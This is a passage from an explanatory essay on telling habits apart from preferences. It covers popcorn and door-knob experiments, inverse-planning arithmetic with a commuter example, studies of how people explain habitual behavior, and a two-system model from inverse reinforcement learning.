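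An overlooked purpose, such as the cinema custom that De Houwer proposed, is harder to rule out. In the second experiment, people with stronger habits were more likely to choose descriptions of eating popcorn such as "part of the movie experience" over ones such as "chewing". People can follow the custom with either hand, so switching hands tests this explanation better than moving to a meeting room. If people were eating for the custom, staleness should still have made little difference after the switch, but it apparently made more. However, eating with the non-dominant hand is awkward, and the custom may not have been worth the extra trouble when the popcorn tasted bad.

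Habit fits the whole table best, but the evidence is only moderately strong. The researchers recruited the cinema and meeting-room groups in different ways, so the groups may have differed in more than their surroundings. The first experiment's key result (p = 0.043) also depends partly on people with weak habits, whose response to freshness shrank in the meeting room. In both experiments, the corresponding result was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for how much people liked the popcorn. Neal and colleagues suggest that the second sample was too small for that analysis. They also excluded 31 people who took no popcorn or ate none, some of whom may have noticed that it was stale.

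Asking people would not have revealed the habit. When the researchers asked 22 others why they ate popcorn at the cinema, 17 said that it tasted good. That may well be true on most evenings, and the taste is probably why many of them acquired the habit.

### Telling the explanations apart

The experiments changed the value of the outcome, the setting or the way people performed the action. An observer can also tell a person the facts, or see what the person does when something blocks the action, such as a transport strike that disrupts a commuter's usual route.

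Information should correct an outdated belief, but it may not stop a habit. The professor who walks to a closed entrance already knows that it is closed. In Wood, Mazar and Neal's (2021) version, he goes to an open doorway once he realizes his mistake. It took the obstacle itself to stop him, and his readiness to use another door suggests that he had no attachment to the first one.

A person who values an activity for itself should miss it when they cannot do it, but missing it does not prove that they value it. Allport quoted an alcoholic who had been confined without drink for months and still had fierce cravings every three weeks. Such a craving can conflict with what a person wants on reflection. Allport also cited experiments in which people returned to an interrupted task even against considerable opposition, and others in which trivial tasks troubled people until they finished them.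 Preventing someone from starting an activity is therefore more informative than stopping them halfway through.

In the table, "the outcome" means the result the person originally wanted from the action. The predictions are tendencies, and a person may fit more than one row.

| Explanation | The outcome loses value | The setting changes | The person learns the facts | Something blocks the action |
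|---|---|---|---|---|
| She values the activity for itself | She continues | She looks for a way to do it in the new setting | She continues, and may say that she enjoys it | She misses it, and a substitute does not satisfy her |
| Habit | She continues in the familiar setting | She tends to stop, unless she has another reason to continue | She agrees that it is pointless but may still do it when distracted | She does something else and seldom goes back to it by choice |
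| Outdated belief about what the action achieves | She stops, if she knows that the outcome has lost value | She continues wherever she thinks it works | She stops | She looks for another way to get the outcome |
| Outdated valuation of the outcome | She continues until she experiences the outcome again | She continues wherever she expects the outcome | She may not change until she experiences the outcome | She looks for another way to get the outcome, and is disappointed when she gets it |
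| A purpose the observer has overlooked | She continues, because she wants something else from it | She continues if it still serves that purpose | She continues, and may be able to name the purpose | She accepts a substitute that serves the same purpose |

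## How inverse planning turns a habit into a preference

An observer who only watches the commuter drive home cannot change what the route is worth or ask questions, so they have to weigh the possible explanations using the drives alone. Inverse planning gives an exact rule for doing this. When the drives come from habit, the rule can make the observer almost certain of a preference the commuter does not have, even if that preference seemed unlikely at first.

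### The formula

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out a widely used version of the rule. An observer who has seen actions a₁ to aₙ works out the probability of each possible goal g:

P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × ∏ₜ [ exp(βQ(aₜ, g)) / Σₐ exp(βQ(a, g)) ]

P(g) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing any actions. The symbol ∏ₜ means that the observer calculates the part in square brackets for each action and multiplies the results.

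Q(aₜ, g) is the value of the t-th action to someone with goal g, including the value of whatever the action leads to. It is computed by looking ahead, whereas the cached value Q(a) in the habit-learning rule comes from past rewards. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, every step carried a small penalty until the agent reached its goal, so the best action was the one that left the smallest total penalty for the rest of the trip.

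The function exp turns each value into a positive number, and Σₐ adds up these numbers for every available action. The part in brackets is the probability that an agent with goal g would choose the observed action. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always chooses the best action. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer does the calculation for every goal and then scales the results to add up to 1.

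To test the formula, Baker and colleagues showed people animations of aliens moving through mazes. In the first two experiments, 16 people judged which of three marked places an alien was heading for. In the third, 23 people predicted the path an alien would take from a new starting point. The best version of the model for the first two experiments allowed an alien to change its goal on the way, and the best version for the third allowed it to stop somewhere before reaching its goal. Their correlations with people's average judgments were 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96 across the three experiments. A version that gave the alien one fixed goal, and so treated any detour as random error, had correlations of 0.82, 0.57 and −0.03.

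In these experiments, people's interpretations of simple movements were similar to the formula's results. But the experiments did not include an agent with a habit, so they do not show that either would be accurate for one. Baker and colleagues also discuss a person who regularly goes a few blocks out of their way at the same point on the way home from work. They take this regularity as a sign of an intention, such as buying groceries, but a habit would produce the same detour.

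### Two drives on the old street

Suppose an observer knows that the commuter has heard about the shortcut and has no errands to run. The observer considers two possible goals, giving goal A a prior of 95% and goal B a prior of 5%. Under goal A, the commuter wants only to get home quickly, and the shortcut is better by 3 units of value. Under goal B, the commuter also likes the old street, and the old route is better by 2 units, so the liking is worth 5 units. β is 1.

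With two routes, the formula depends only on the difference between their values. A commuter with goal A takes the old route with probability 1/(1 + exp(3)), or about 4.7%. A commuter with goal B takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. A drive on the old route is therefore about 18.6 times as likely under goal B as under goal A.

The observer starts with odds of 5 to 95 in favor of goal B. One drive on the old route multiplies those odds by 18.6, to about 93 to 95, or a probability of about 49%. A second drive multiplies them by the same factor and raises the probability to about 95%. After ten drives, the odds are more than 200 billion to one.

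If the commuter is driving from habit and wants only to get home, the observer has become certain of something false within two working weeks. The arithmetic is correct, but the observer wrongly assumes that a commuter can end up on the old street only by wanting to be there or by making a random error. Random errors this large are rare, so the observer concludes that the commuter wants to be there.

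### Why random noise does not represent habit

The observer might try to be more cautious by lowering β to 0.1, which assumes that the commuter chooses much less reliably. A commuter with goal A would then take the old route about 43% of the time, and a commuter with goal B about 55%. Each drive on the old route is only 1.29 times as likely under goal B, so the observer learns much less from it.

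But each drive still moves the observer toward goal B, whose probability reaches about 41% after ten drives and 90% after twenty, or about a month of commuting. The extra noise only delays the error, and the observer now takes just as long to correctly recognize a commuter who really does like the old street.

No value of β solves the problem, because noise can at most make the two routes equally likely. A commuter who wants to get home quickly but chooses by tossing a coin has about a one in a thousand chance of taking the old route ten times in a row. Suppose the observer assumes that a commuter with goal A chooses by coin toss, while one with goal B chooses with β at 1. Ten drives on the old route still raise the probability of goal B to about 94%. But a habit can make all ten drives on the old route practically certain, whatever the commuter's goal.

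In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) describe the same difficulty with a person who has three walking routes to work and takes a longer one four days in a row. If the observer knows that the person wants the shortest route, the standard noise model still predicts that route on the fifth day with high confidence. This is because the model treats each day's choice as independent given the person's goal, so four identical mistakes do not raise the predicted probability of a fifth. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that real people tend to do the same thing in the same situation, for reasons that include consistent biases and muscle memory.

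Their observer predicts badly because it holds the goal fixed, but an observer who is inferring the goal can predict well by revising the inferred goal. After watching the commuter drive on the old street a few times, this second observer correctly predicts that the commuter will do it again, but only by assuming that the commuter likes it there.

Another possible solution is to estimate the amount of noise from the behavior itself. In a post on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans tried this on a simulated procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task and leaves it until the last possible day. After six days, a model with an unknown amount of noise put a very high probability on the task not being worth the work to her. When she finally did it, the model's estimate of the task's value to her went back to about where it had started, because the model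 could fit the whole sequence only by treating her choices as very noisy. A second model, which allowed for a tendency to put off unpleasant work, never put a high probability on her not caring about the task.

Alice eventually did something that a person who did not care would be unlikely to do. But a commuter with a firm habit may never take the shortcut, so the observer may never see evidence against the supposed preference.

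### Allowing for a habit

Now suppose the observer returns to a β of 1 but adds a 30% chance that the commuter always takes the old route out of habit. This chance is the same under either goal because the old route was the best way home for both kinds of commuter before the shortcut opened. Without the habit, the commuter still chooses with a β of 1.

Under goal A, ten drives on the old route have a probability of almost exactly 30%. A habit would certainly produce them, and a commuter choosing afresh each evening would almost never do so. Under goal B, the probability is:

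0.3 + 0.7 × 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

The ten drives are therefore only about 1.7 times as likely under goal B, so they raise the probability of goal B from 5% to about 8%. The table compares the three versions of the calculation when every drive is on the old route.

| Drives on the old route | Little noise (β = 1) | A lot of noise (β = 0.1) | Little noise and a 30% chance of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
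| 1 | 49% | 6% | 13% |
| 2 | 95% | 8% | 13% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 41% | 8% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 6% |

The difference arises because the observer in the first two versions counts each drive as a separate choice that the commuter's goal could have changed, so each one is new evidence about the goal. If a single habit produced all ten drives, the commuter would have taken the old route every time under either goal. The drives are then strong evidence of the habit and no evidence about the goal. After ten drives, the observer in this example is about 97% sure that the commuter has the habit.

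The probability of goal B even falls after the second drive. At this level of noise, a commuter who likes the old street but has no habit would still take the shortcut about one evening in eight. The longer an unbroken run of old-route drives gets, therefore, the more it looks like habit.

An observer who allows for habit can miss a real preference. Suppose a commuter loves the old street and deliberately chooses it every evening. This commuter's ten drives look the same as the habitual commuter's, so the observer again gives the liking a probability of only 8%. Watching for longer would not correct this. Because a habit is possible under both goals, no number of drives on the old route can be more than 3.3 times (1 divided by 0.3) as likely under goal B as under goal A. The probability of goal B therefore cannot rise above about 15%, however strong the liking is.

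The result also depends heavily on the assumed 30% chance of habit. If the observer had assumed 1% instead, ten drives would have raised the probability of goal B to about 60%. The drives provide little evidence about which figure is right for people in general, so the observer has to get it from another source, such as studies of how common habits are.

The habit in this example is also too rigid. Suppose the commuter takes the old route nine times and the shortcut once. A habit that always selects the old route could not have produced the shortcut drive, so the observer rules out habit and treats all ten drives as deliberate. The nine drives on the old street then make the observer almost certain that the commuter likes it. The observer would therefore misread a habitual commuter who took the shortcut once because of a police diversion. In a better model, the habit would occasionally fail.

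### The general argument

The commuter's case is an instance of a more general argument with four premises:

1. The observer explains each action by the agent's goals and beliefs, plus random errors that are independent of one another.
2. The agent has a habit of repeating an action that no longer serves its goals.
3. Independent random errors are unlikely to produce the same costly action many times in a row.
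4. The observer considers possible some goal or belief that the agent does not have, but that would make the repeated action a good choice.

If all four are true, repetition will make the observer increasingly confident of something false about the agent. The error could be about what the agent knows instead of what it prefers. If the observer thought that the commuter might not know about the shortcut, the drives would also be evidence of ignorance. The observer's priors would then help determine whether it concluded that the commuter liked the old street or didn't know about the shortcut.

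The third premise is arithmetic, but the others can be false. Psychologists who think that habits always serve a current goal would reject the second. They might say that the commuter wants to get home without thinking about the route. Even if they are right, an observer who considers only speed and a liking for the street as motives will still infer that the commuter likes the street. The observer would be right that the commuter gets something out of the old route, but wrong about what it is.

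The fourth premise fails if no goal the observer considers would explain the behavior well. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, give an example that involves inattention instead of habit. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice on the road and fitted a standard inverse reinforcement learning model to 100 of the driver's trips. The model could adjust the amount of noise, how much the driver cared about the future, and a bonus for driving on ice. Even the best fit was poor. The simulated driver had driven over two icy patches about equally often, whereas the fitted driver mostly used one, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to arrive.

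A researcher who saw such a poor fit might suspect that the model was wrong. The commuter's drives would give no such warning, because a strong liking for the old street would explain every one of them. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that an observer has found the right goal. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behavior correctly 99% of the time.

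The fourth premise is usually easy to satisfy. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that under most models of behavior, several reward functions fit the same behavior. An algorithm that searches through many reward functions will therefore often find one that makes a habit look sensible.

The first premise remains, and it is the one researchers can change by building a different model. Banerjee and colleagues note that standard methods still assume that people act at least approximately optimally. Some models relax this assumption without adding habits. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) allow an agent to have false beliefs. In one of their scenarios, a student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building,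 finds a Lebanese truck there and returns to the Korean one. Human observers inferred that the student had been hoping for a Mexican truck, and the model produced the same inference. The model predicted people's judgments well, but the researchers had left out five of their 78 scenarios because they did not fit the assumption of a rational agent. The test therefore provides little evidence about behavior that planning cannot explain.

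In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) replace random errors with limited planning. Their agent looks only some way ahead, acts on an incomplete plan and then replans, so it can run into dead ends. This explains some mistakes much better than random errors do, but the agent still makes every plan in pursuit of its current goal. In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that existing programs that simulate people also mostly choose actions to satisfy goals, plans or desires, and largely overlook habits.

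Skalse and Abate think no realistic model of human behavior will ever be completely accurate. They argue that the important question is whether a small error in the model leads to a small or a large error in the inferred reward function. In the commuter's case the error can be large. Ignoring even a 1% chance of habit raises the probability of a liking after ten drives from about 60% to near certainty.

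### When habits do reveal preferences

One objection is that this confound matters little in practice. People form habits by doing things that reward them, so an observer who treats a habit as a preference will usually be right. Rebar's survey gives this some support, since about seven in ten of the actions started by habit also matched the person's intentions.

The objection is sound when a person's tastes and circumstances have not changed and they have enough experience of the alternatives. Consider an office worker who tried all the nearby cafés years ago and has bought coffee at the best one ever since. If the cafés and the worker's tastes have not changed, habit and planning produce the same choice. An observer who wrongly assumes that the worker compares the cafés every morning will still correctly infer which one the worker prefers.

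The same calculation can treat a habit as evidence of a preference. The 30% chance of habit was the same under both goals because the shortcut had not existed when the commuter's habit formed. Suppose instead that both routes had been open for years. A commuter who wanted only speed would almost certainly have settled on the shortcut, so the chance of habitually taking the old route might be 30% under goal B but only 1% under goal A. Ten drives on the old route would then raise the probability of goal B from 5% to about 72%, compared with 8% in the earlier case. The observer still puts the probability that the drives are habitual at about 71%, but the habit is now evidence that the commuter likes the old route, because a commuter who didn't would probably have formed a different habit.

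The objection fails when circumstances have changed since the habit formed, as they did when the shortcut opened. It also fails when tastes have changed, as when someone chose a street for its bookshop but has since lost interest in books. How soon the habit adjusts, if at all, depends on what it stores. If a person never tried the alternatives, the habit may show only that the first option was good enough. For example, a commuter who followed a neighbor's directions on the first day and never tried another street has not shown a preference for that street over the others.

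Even a habit that is still rewarding can be a poor guide to what a person values on reflection. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's smoking accurately without identifying what they value. Each cigarette may bring some relief, so the habit reflects a reward, but one the smoker would rather not pursue.

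How much these failures matter depends on why the observer is inferring a reward function. Skalse and Abate distinguish between inferring one to imitate someone and inferring one to understand what they want. A false reward function can be adequate for imitation. While nothing changes, an observer can predict tomorrow's drive just by knowing which way the commuter went yesterday. Knowing what the commuter wants becomes useful when there is a new choice to make, such as whether a colleague giving them a lift should take the shortcut. But that choice arises because circumstances have changed, and a habit formed before the change may no longer match what the commuter wants.

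## Whether people notice habits when they explain behavior

An inverse-planning model that leaves out habits can wrongly infer a preference from a habit. People have a concept of habit. They talk about their own habits, complain about other people's, and know roughly how habits form. This should help them avoid the same error if they think of habit when explaining what someone did. Experiments suggest that people readily consider habit when the situation points to it, but often overlook it otherwise.

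### Predicting a driver's route

Gershman and colleagues showed 264 people a map of a driver's workplace and home, and asked them to predict the driver's route on each trip. The driver always took the shortest way home, twice for some participants and eight times for others. Then a shortcut opened. After two trips, 94% of participants predicted that the driver would take it, and after eight trips, 86% did. Repetition made participants somewhat less likely to expect the driver to take the efficient route, but most in both groups still did.

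The researchers then revealed that the driver had kept to the old route, and asked participants to explain why. They counted explanations that contained words such as "habit", "routine", "usual" and "autopilot". By this count, 43% of participants mentioned habit after two trips and 57% after eight. Many people who had not expected a habit thought of one when they had to explain a puzzling action. This count may be too high, because the list also included "familiar" and "always", which someone could use to describe a preference.

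The drop from 94% to 86% may not reflect an understanding of habit either. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that participants who saw the driver choose a route eight times may have become more confident that the driver preferred it. These participants would have made the same error as an inverse planner, but their predictions would look as if they had allowed for habit. Participants could also have predicted the old route without explaining the driver's behavior. Ho, Saxe and Cushman point out in *Planning with Theory of Mind* (2022) that an observer can learn what someone does in a situation and expect the same again without attributing any belief or desire to them.

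In two follow-up experiments, participants read about a commuter and judged how likely he was to take a new shortcut after 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 or 100 days of commuting. For 51 participants, the instructions explained that he might miss the shortcut if he had formed a habit, and that the habit's strength might change with the number of trips. The average correlation between the number of days and the predicted chance of the old route was 0.57 in this group. It was 0.06, not significantly different from zero, among the 33 others, whose instructions did not mention habit.

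The 0.57 is not very surprising, since the instructions more or less told people that the number of trips mattered. Even so, this group put the chance of the old route below one half after 20 days, and their estimates leveled off at about one half. The 0.06 is more informative because it suggests that people did not think of habit on their own. It is also some evidence against the idea that they treat repetition as a sign of preference, since they should then have thought Bob more attached to his route after 100 days than after five. But this group was small, and reading a number may affect people less than watching the trips.

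### A door knob that sticks

Gershman and colleagues found much stronger effects with another story. A man starts a new job and learns that his office door knob works if he turns it clockwise but sticks if he turns it the other way. The researchers varied which way the knobs turned at his home and asked participants which way he would turn the one at work. In a second experiment, he was either late and turned the knob immediately, or early and hesitated first. The table shows the average predictions, from 0 (definitely the wrong way) to 100 (definitely the right way).

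| How he acts | Home knobs turn clockwise | Home knobs turn counterclockwise |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 83 | 41 |
| Immediately | 85 | 33 |
| After hesitating | 84 | 64 |

When the man's habit favored the wrong action, participants thought he was slightly more likely than not to make the mistake, even though he had been told about the knob. They thought the mistake was more likely if he was in a hurry and less likely if he hesitated. In a third experiment, he was either thinking hard about a meeting with his boss or free of distracting thoughts. The average prediction was 54 when he was preoccupied and 67 when he was not, and the gap was wider if he had the wrong habit. These intuitions are consistent with experiments on real habits, in which people fall back on a practiced response when they have little time to prepare another.

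The researchers told other participants that the man had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague in the office for the day. Participants chose one of three explanations: he was used to turning knobs that way, it was an accident, or he wanted to trap the colleague. When his knobs at home turned the way he had turned this one, 32 of 41 people chose habit, eight chose accident and one chose intent to trap. When his knobs at home turned the other way, nine chose habit, 27 chose accident and five chose intent to trap.

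Participants also blamed him less when he had the habit, with an average rating of 48 on a 100-point scale compared with 69 when he did not. One participant wrote that the man without the habit "seemed to do it just for spite". In a follow-up, 40 people explained the mistake and rated the blame. The habit made a smaller difference this time, 30 compared with 39. People who called the mistake an accident blamed him more than people who called it a habit. Gershman and colleagues suggest that an accident looks like carelessness, whereas a habit pulls a person toward the mistake. They note that Anglo-American law makes no such allowance and generally treats habitual acts as voluntary.

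People can therefore use the concept of habit sensibly, but these experiments made it easy. Participants had just read about the knobs at home, and habit was one of the three explanations offered. More importantly, a preference was a poor explanation because hardly anyone would want to trap a colleague on their first day at work. A preference is more plausible when a commuter takes an old street, because the commuter could easily like it. The door-knob experiments do not show whether people would still think of habit when a preference explains the action just as well, which is when an observer is most likely to infer a false preference.

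### Whether people see too few habits

Gershman and colleagues suspect that people attribute less behavior to habit than they should. They compare their route experiment with a virtual maze study in which most participants who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. In the route experiment, only 14% of observers expected the driver to miss the shortcut after eight trips.

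These two figures measure different things. If every observer had thought there was a 40% chance that the driver would keep to the old route, all of them would have predicted the shortcut, and the 14% would have been zero. People in a maze can also keep to the old route because they never noticed the shortcut, rather than because they knew about it and acted from habit. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that they have no estimate of how often real people would act from habit in the situations they described, so they cannot say whether their participants attributed too little behavior to habit.

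They do offer a reason to expect such a bias. Planning often takes conscious attention, while habits can run without it, so people may notice their own plans more often than their own habits. They may then assume that other people's behavior also comes mostly from plans. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, goes further and cites the 2016 experiments as evidence that people see goal-directed reasoning in others far more often than it occurs. The experiments do not support a claim this strong, although Cushman was one of the researchers who ran them.

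More recent research shows that people often notice automatic behavior, at least when asked about it. In Ullman and Bass's *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People* (2024), 2,962 Americans recalled their interactions with other people over the past week. On average, they judged that the other person had behaved automatically in about 45% of these interactions. Few answers were near that average, and most clustered around 30% or 70%.

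The 45% does little to support estimates of how much daily behavior is habitual, although it is close to some of them. Ullman and Bass asked about "automatic" or "scripted" behavior, and at least 35% of the examples people gave came from customer service. Scripted behavior can still serve a current goal. For example, a cashier who asks every customer the same question may be following the manager's instructions and may want to keep the job.

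In a second study, people watched short video clips, including advertisements, news reports and cooking videos, and some of them rated how automatic the speaker seemed. When Ullman and Bass repeatedly split these raters into two random groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.94. People evidently respond to the same signs of automatic behavior, but nobody had measured whether the speakers were acting automatically. The raters could all have mistaken a carefully rehearsed, sincere speech for automatic behavior.

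People may call a behavior a habit and still explain it by a desire. Roth and Marsella (2026), in *Theory of mind on demand*, asked 40 people in Britain to name beliefs, goals, habits, preferences and other mental states of six people or groups, such as their mother or the police, and to explain each answer. One participant inferred that a friend preferred blonde women because all his girlfriends had been blonde. Another inferred that a friend had a habit of learning because the friend had enrolled in many courses. A third described recycling as their mother's habit and explained it by her wish to help the planet.

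In these answers, "habit" seems to mean anything a person does regularly, whatever the reason. If most people use the word this way, some of the 57% who mentioned habit in the route experiment may have thought the driver liked the old route. But the study was small and exploratory, and its questions named each kind of mental state, so it does not show which kind people would think of first.

Children take time to understand that a habit can work against a goal. Gershman and colleagues saw reasons to expect this understanding to come either early or late. A habit does not depend on what a person believes, which should make it easy for children to reason about, but children also find it hard to predict actions they know to be unwise. Later research favors late understanding. At every age tested, from five to ten, children expected people to act in line with their goals, but older children better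 understood that a habit can make someone persist with a poor choice.

### Explaining one's own coffee

One might expect people to be better at recognizing their own habits, since they know their own history and can notice when their mind is elsewhere. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood (2022) compared people's explanations of their behavior with what predicted it. They studied everyday coffee drinking in 112 American college students, and helping in an online experiment with 809 adults.

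*Wake up and smell the habit* (Miller, 2022), a University of Southern California news release, reports that the coffee drinkers rated tiredness about twice as important as habit as a reason for drinking coffee. The researchers then tracked the participants' coffee drinking for a week and found that habit predicted behavior at least as well as the inner states people had emphasized, as in the helping experiment.

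Participants still made this error when they had an incentive to be accurate, so it was probably not just carelessness or an attempt to sound thoughtful. They also made it when explaining other people's behavior. These findings are better evidence for Gershman and colleagues' suspicion than the maze comparison, because Mazar and Wood measured how well habit predicted the same behavior that people were explaining.

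The size of the error is harder to judge. Tiredness changes through the day and people may rate it imprecisely, which would make it look like a weaker influence than it is. People with strong coffee habits also tend to like coffee, so a measure of habit may partly reflect a lasting preference. Wood and Mazar themselves mention in *To break unhealthy habits, stop obsessing over willpower* that a habit can keep someone enjoying a good cup of coffee every morning. A student who says "I was tired" may therefore be right that they wanted coffee, even if tiredness wasn't why they went to the coffee shop.

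### Inventing reasons for a habit

Someone who gives a false reason for a habit may come to believe it. In rationalization, a person who has already acted works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and then often adopts them. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction". Those beliefs and desires did not cause the action, but Cushman argues that adopting them can be useful because habits, instincts and social norms contain lessons from past experience. A person can plan with those lessons only after turning them into beliefs and desires.

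Habits are a difficult case for Cushman's theory because habits and planning draw on the same experiences and rewards. A person who habitually eats cake learns nothing by concluding that they like cake, since they already knew that from eating it. Cushman replies that people can forget the facts behind a habit, or never notice them, just as they may remember liking a restaurant but not what they ate there. Working out a reason for the habit could recover some of those facts.

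Cushman also argues that a habit can reveal useful steps toward a goal. For example, a tennis player who habitually rushes to the net after serving may decide that she was trying to win the point while her opponent was off balance. She already wanted to win the point, but she now has an intermediate goal that she can use to plan other points.

Rationalization helps only while the habit is still a good guide. Suppose a commuter keeps taking their old route after a shortcut has made it obsolete, and explains this by deciding that they like the street. The habit has then led them to form a new desire, which gives them a reason to refuse the shortcut. Cushman accepts that rationalization sometimes misleads people and claims only that it is useful on average.

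If people adopt the desires they invent, an observer's false inference can become true. The philosopher Adina Roskies similarly argues, in a commentary published with Cushman's article, that once people act on a desire they have adopted, it is no longer a fiction to say they have it.

In another commentary, Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka describe a dog walker who avoids a river path partly from impulse, then decides they must be afraid of it. The next day the impulse is still there, and the new fear adds to it. If the walker explains their behavior the same way each time, the fear keeps growing although they have learned nothing new about the river. An observer makes a similar mistake by counting ten habitual drives as ten separate signs that a commuter likes the street.

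Experiments suggest that any one rationalization has a small effect. In one of Cushman's main examples, researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen one vacation destination over another, and people then liked the "chosen" one more. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, calculates that their ratings moved by about 0.07 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 1%. In two classic experiments from the 1950s, the shifts were about 11% and 13%. None of these experiments involved a habit that people had been explaining to themselves for years, so they don't show how much the effects of such explanations can add up.

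Stafford also doubts that a wrong explanation proves that people have no access to the real one. In a 1978 experiment, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the right, but gave other reasons when asked why. Stafford argues that the question was impossible to answer properly, so it may have been reasonable to offer an implausible answer. The coffee drinkers' question was easier to answer, since tiredness and habit are both sensible reasons to drink coffee.

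Altay and Mercier (2020) agree that rationalization is an adaptation but think it serves to protect a person's reputation, not to improve decisions. On their account, rationalizations affect later behavior because other people hold us to what we have said. A commuter who tells a colleague that they love the old street might keep driving down it to seem consistent. The colleague would see the commuter's words and actions match, even though the commuter didn't particularly like the street.

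### Human judgments as a standard

Researchers often test a goal-inference system by comparing its answers with people's, as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum did with their inverse-planning model. A close match shows that the system interprets behavior much as people do. If people overlook habits, a system could match their answers perfectly while mistaking a commuter's habitual route for a preferred one, and a system that correctly recognized the habit would get a lower score.

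Asking more people does not solve this problem, because averaging doesn't remove errors that people share. The wording of the question may matter more. In the experiments with Bob, the number of trips affected people's judgments only when the instructions mentioned habit. The question "What does this person want?" assumes a goal, so it may lead people to mistake habits for preferences. Asking "Is this a habit?" may cause the opposite error, such as calling the retired man's walk to the café a habit when he goes to see his friends.

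Self-reports have a similar weakness, but it affects people's accounts of why they do something more than their accounts of what they like. The coffee study shows that people can be wrong about why they act. The moviegoers who ate stale popcorn from habit still rated it poorly, so their ratings showed a dislike that was not evident from their eating.

A commuter asked why they drive down the old street may therefore invent a liking for it. They would not have to explain anything if asked whether they would mind taking another route and getting home ten minutes earlier. It would be safer to ask this first, in case explaining changes their answer, although Stafford's figures suggest the effect would be small.

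To test whether a system can recognize habits, researchers need cases in which they know from other evidence that a person is acting from habit. Devaluation experiments, an obvious source of such cases, have rarely produced clear habits in people.

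## Adding habit to the model of the agent, and the limits of doing so

The obvious way to avoid mistaking habits for preferences in inverse planning is to add habit to the model of the agent. In the commuter's case, the 30% chance of habit was only an assumption. Researchers in machine learning and economics have instead given the automatic part of behavior its own term in the model and tried to estimate its size from what people do. This works only when something in the data affects the automatic part and the preference differently.

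### A craving and a plan

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models a person as two systems, each with its own reward function. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. System 1 suggests an action, which system 2 can override at a mental cost. The person chooses the action a that maximizes:

r₂(a) − ψ(r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

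The reward functions of the two systems are r₁ and r₂, and a* is the action with the highest r₁. The term in brackets is therefore the system-1 reward the person gives up by choosing a, and ψ is the penalty for each unit given up.

Suppose someone on a diet can have a donut or a kale smoothie. The donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, and the smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. The formula gives −1 for the donut, whatever ψ is, because eating the donut doesn't override system 1. It gives 1 − ψ for the smoothie. The person therefore chooses the smoothie if ψ is at most 2 and the donut if ψ is higher.

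The threshold is higher if the person is ordering a snack for tomorrow, because system 1 discounts future rewards more steeply than system 2. If a reward one day away keeps 60% of its value for system 1 and 99% for system 2, the threshold rises to 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 would eat a donut today but order a smoothie for tomorrow.

Peysakhovich placed simulated agents of this kind on a grid with a donut in one square and a smoothie in another, using the same discount rates and a ψ of 5. Agents that started close to the donut ate it. Those that started in the far corner walked to the smoothie, but took a detour around the donut. The size of the detour depended on what system 1 expected the agent to do later. In a "naive" version, system 1 assumed it would control the agent from the next step on, so every step away from the donut carried a penalty and the agent stayed well away from it. In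 a "sophisticated" version, system 1 took the agent's later choices into account, and the agent passed one square from the donut.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inferred that both kinds of agent liked donuts. It allows only one reward function, so only a positive reward for donuts could explain why agents that started near one ate it. An assistant relying on this result would offer the dieter a donut when system 2 would rather have nothing. The adapted method fitted both reward functions and correctly inferred that only system 1 liked donuts.

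That success depended on knowing which version of system 1 the agent had. When Peysakhovich fitted the sophisticated model to naive agents, it still got the order of preferences right, but the naive model gave the wrong answer for sophisticated agents. An observer who correctly assumes that a person has an automatic system can still infer a false preference by misjudging how that system looks ahead.

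System 1 in this model is a craving for immediate reward, not a habit built by repetition. It has a fixed reward function and plans how to get that reward. If donuts became disgusting, r₁ for the donut would fall and the agent would stop eating them at once, whereas an agent acting from habit would keep eating them. Peysakhovich suggests that system 1 might get its rewards from experience, much like a cached value, but the model leaves out learning. The experiment therefore shows how a correction for habit might work, but it doesn't test one.

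The model also assumes that r₂ is what the person really wants. Peysakhovich states this as a condition for judging whether an intervention helps. This assumption is easy to accept for a dieter who regrets every donut, but harder for someone who breaks a diet now and then and is glad of it. An observer who has fitted both reward functions still has to decide which one to serve.

### Why one choice is not enough

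In a single choice, a two-system agent looks the same as an agent with one reward function. Since r₁(a*) is the same for every action, maximizing Peysakhovich's formula is the same as maximizing r₂(a) + ψr₁(a). If ψ is 5, this sum is 4 for the donut and 1 for the smoothie. A person with one reward function that gave those two numbers would make the same choice.

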